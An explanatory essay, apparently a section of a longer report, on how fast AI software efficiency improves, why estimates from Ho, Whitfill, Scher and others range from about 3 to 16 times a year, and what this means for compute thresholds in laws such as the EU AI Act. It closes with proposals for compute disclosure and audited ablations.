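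Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by METR's time horizon. The horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes the method. Because horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the horizon grows as a power of effective compute:

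growth in horizon = γ × (growth in compute + growth in software efficiency)

All three growth rates are logarithmic. Comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families gives γ. The growth rates of horizons and compute are roughly known, so the formula can be solved for the growth rate of software efficiency. The resulting estimate is that software efficiency improves by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

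Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, gives his own guess of 10 in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI. The last column of the table shows how long a tenfold saving in compute would take at the central rate, calculated as ln(10)/ln(rate).

| Source | Central rate per year | Range | Time for a tenfold saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 2.1 years |
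| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 2 to 40 (95%) | 1.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 (95% intervals for the three Llama families) | 1.3 years |
| Scher, median of fitted lines | 16 | 2 to 30,000 (individual lines) | 10 months |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | 1 year |

Epoch AI's essay, the source of the first two ranges, rounds the 3.5 to 3. The estimates also differ in scope, as the 2024 study covers only pretraining, while Ho's guess includes post-training.

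### Why the estimates differ

The datasets are small. The main estimate by Ho and colleagues takes its value of k from only 12 Llama models. The rate is 4 using only the Llama 2 models and 20 using only the Llama 3.1 models. Ho and colleagues could find no good reason for the difference.

Compute and date also rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them deserves the credit. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the best models improved by 0.55 points a year. Training compute for notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, according to a figure cited by Gundlach and colleagues. The formula then gives a rate of:

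e^(0.55/k) / 4.1

This is 24 if k is 0.12, 6.4 if k is 0.168 and 3.0 if k is 0.22. All three values of k come from the paper, the last from a fit to every model with a compute estimate. Outsiders who agree on how fast models improve and how fast compute grows can therefore still disagree about software progress by a factor of eight.

Differences between laboratories, which the 2024 study did not account for, can also bias the estimate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much data and compute to use partly according to how good their methods are. If developers with better methods also train on more text, the fit attributes too much of the improvement to text and understates software progress. The fit overstates progress if they instead need less text to stay ahead. In a simulation with a true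 rate of 45 per cent a year, moderate correlations in these two directions produced estimates of 16.5 and 93 per cent respectively.

Whitfill suspects that the 2024 figure is too high. The 2024 study's fit gave an exponent of about 0.04 for the effect of training data on loss, while controlled experiments with a fixed recipe gave about 0.37. The method divides yearly improvement by this exponent, so an exponent at one-ninth of its true value would make the estimated growth rate nine times too high. An apparent tripling each year would then be growth of about 13 per cent a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate. The 2024 study attributes the low exponent to the scale of the models in its data.

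Giving each developer its own term in the formula can reduce this bias. Mertens and colleagues did this and found that progress shared across developers had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute over about 20 months, or roughly 3.5 times as much per year. But a fixed term can't account for a company whose methods improve faster than its competitors'.

The compute figures mostly leave out post-training, but the scores include its benefits. Suppose a new model matches an old one with a third of the pretraining compute, then uses the same amount again for reinforcement learning. The actual saving is a factor of 1.5, but an outsider who counts only pretraining sees a factor of 3. Scher believes post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most models in the sample. xAI's Grok 4 is an exception, and exceptions may become more common as developers do more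 reinforcement learning. The main estimate Epoch AI found of the annual gain from post-training alone is an informal factor of 3 from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

Comparing OpenAI's GPT-5 with Grok 4 shows how badly these methods can fail. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, with an estimated fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues note that a careless analysis would turn this into an annual improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times. The fivefold difference is between two companies at nearly the same time, so converting it into a yearly rate makes no sense. The rate is also very sensitive to errors in the compute estimates. If the true ratio were 2.5 instead of 5, it would fall to about 60,000 times.

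Scher left Grok 4 out of the main analysis because its compute estimate was too uncertain. Including models with such estimates produced a rate of 2.65 × 10^16 for one of the scores. Outliers like this have little effect on a median taken over many scores. For example, removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models that critics suspected of distorting the result, lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16. The case for a rate of at least severalfold a year is therefore reasonably good, but it is hard to tell from these data whether the rate is closer to 3 or 16.

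### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

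Software progress gradually lets developers reach the same capability with less compute than a fixed threshold. The table shows how much compute a capability that needs exactly 10^25 FLOP today would need later, at several annual rates of software progress.

| Annual rate | Time for a tenfold saving | Compute needed after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
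| 10 | 1 year | 10^22 FLOP |
| 50 | 7 months | 8 × 10^19 FLOP |

The last figure is only about twice what nanochat used to match GPT-2, so a rate of 50 almost certainly could not continue for three years. Even at a rate of 3, within a few years developers could train a model with the capabilities the EU threshold was meant to catch using much less compute than the threshold. Catch-up progress is the relevant kind here because the law applies to followers as well as leaders. Followers can also use distillation, so regulators should give some weight to the higher estimates.

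Regulators could lower the threshold each year to compensate. The EU act allows the European Commission to amend its threshold in response to algorithmic improvements. But a lower threshold also covers many less capable models. If efficiency tripled each year, the EU figure would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. At the cost per FLOP implied by DeepSeek's figures for V3, a training run of that size would cost about $600,000, which many small companies could afford. Most of their models would be less efficient than the best and would lack the capability in question.

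A compute threshold can also treat similar models differently on the day it takes effect. If lawmakers had set the threshold between the estimated compute of GPT-5 and Grok 4, it would have covered Grok 4 and exempted GPT-5, although the two performed about equally well.

These problems are less serious if a law is meant to cover only the developers with the largest training runs. Frontier companies usually use efficiency gains to train better models, not to cut their budgets, so their largest runs are likely to stay above a fixed compute threshold. Compute is also more practical than test scores because a developer can estimate it before training starts, which lets a regulator require precautions before the model exists.

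### Capability scores and time horizons

Regulators and researchers can also track what models can do, without trying to explain why they improved. Any single benchmark is useful for only a few years at most, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 per cent. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, using this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

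C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model with C equal to D scores 50 per cent. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. On a made-up benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, GPT-4 would score 31 per cent and GPT-5 would score 79 per cent. Models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests. Epoch AI uses the same approach, with different units, for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

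The scale records the combined effect of data, architecture, optimisers, post-training and compute, so it can't show on its own which of them caused a change in the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that improvement at the frontier nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. Reasoning models probably contributed later, but the acceleration began several months before they appeared. The acceleration may also be partly noise, since the detection method raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations with no real acceleration.

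A single overall score also hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A developer could therefore make a large gain in one important skill while its overall score barely changed.

Developers could also raise the index by training for the tests it includes. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that major developers had reported with ones they had not. Models appeared 0.12 points more capable on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that tuning for tests had not badly distorted the overall trend, though it doesn't rule out distortion for individual models.

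Time horizons are easier to interpret because their unit is the length of a task. They agree fairly well with the combined scale, which explains 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. But they are harder to produce, because researchers need both tasks long enough to challenge new models and records of how long people take to do them. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the horizon may be a poor guide to other kinds of work.

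The lack of an explanation becomes a problem when people use these measures to forecast. Whitfill and colleagues calculated that models would succeed at month-long tasks half the time by 2029 if the past trend continues, but not until 2033 if compute growth slows in line with OpenAI's spending projections. The later date assumes that developers need compute to find better algorithms as well as to train larger models. If progress depends more on researchers or on AI systems that do research, the delay could be shorter. The horizon data alone isn't enough to tell which assumption is right.

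Prices are another public measure. Scher cites a 2025 study in which the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The study's estimate of the part due to better algorithms, for open models and after allowing for cheaper hardware, was a factor of about 3 a year. This figure is for the cost of running models, which can fall without any improvement in training.

### What disclosure would add

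Developers could make these estimates much more reliable without publishing their full recipes. The simplest step would be to report separately the compute used for pretraining, for post-training, and for producing synthetic data or training a teacher model. Outsiders could then compare GPT-5 and Grok 4, for instance, without guessing how much reinforcement learning each had received.

Developers could round each figure to the nearest power of two. The ratio between two models' figures would then be wrong by at most a factor of two, which is still more accurate than many outside estimates, and the details of a company's spending would stay hidden. But even rounded figures would reveal something about strategy, such as a sudden shift towards reinforcement learning, so a company might prefer to give them only to a regulator or auditor.

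Compute figures alone would not separate better software from other differences between companies. Whitfill suggests experiments that vary compute or algorithms directly, or data from cases where something unrelated to a developer's methods changed how much compute it had. An unexpected delay in chip deliveries might be one such case.

A developer could run such an experiment by training models at several compute budgets with its current recipe and with an old one. Runs at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP with each recipe would take about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, or 0.4 per cent of the estimated compute for a frontier pretraining run. At DeepSeek's cost per FLOP, they would cost about $4 million. The results would show the saving at each scale and whether it grows with compute. Tuning both recipes properly, repeating runs and making old code work on new chips would raise the cost.

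Every developer would need to use the same old recipe, because the measured rate depends on the starting point. A fully open recipe, such as one used for Ai2's OLMo models, could serve without exposing anyone's past secrets. An auditor would have to check that the developer had tuned the old recipe as carefully as the new one. The developer should also compare the recipes on shared tests instead of loss, because their data and tokenisers may differ.

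Auditors would need ablation results to find out which changes produced the gain. The developer could summarise these results by giving a range for the gain from each broad group of changes, such as data, architecture, optimiser and post-training, and the measured gain from all of them combined. The combined figure is essential because separate gains often don't multiply. For the same reason, the developer should state whether it measured each group by adding it to the old recipe or by removing it from the new one. Auditors could choose a few results to repeat with new random seeds.

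This is the most sensitive kind of disclosure. If competitors learned that a company had doubled its efficiency through data alone, they would know to look for gains in their own data, even without seeing the company's. Confidential audits would reduce that risk but not remove it, and the public would have to trust the auditor's summary. Some developers may accept more openness than a confidential audit, since Microsoft AI has already published some of its own test results.

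The cost of ablations also depends on how much detail auditors require. Summaries of tests a developer has already run would cost little, but most of those tests use small models. Repeating a full frontier run with one component removed could double the training bill. Auditors could instead ask for ablations at two or three intermediate sizes, which would show whether a gain grows or shrinks as models get larger. They would still have to extrapolate to the final model.
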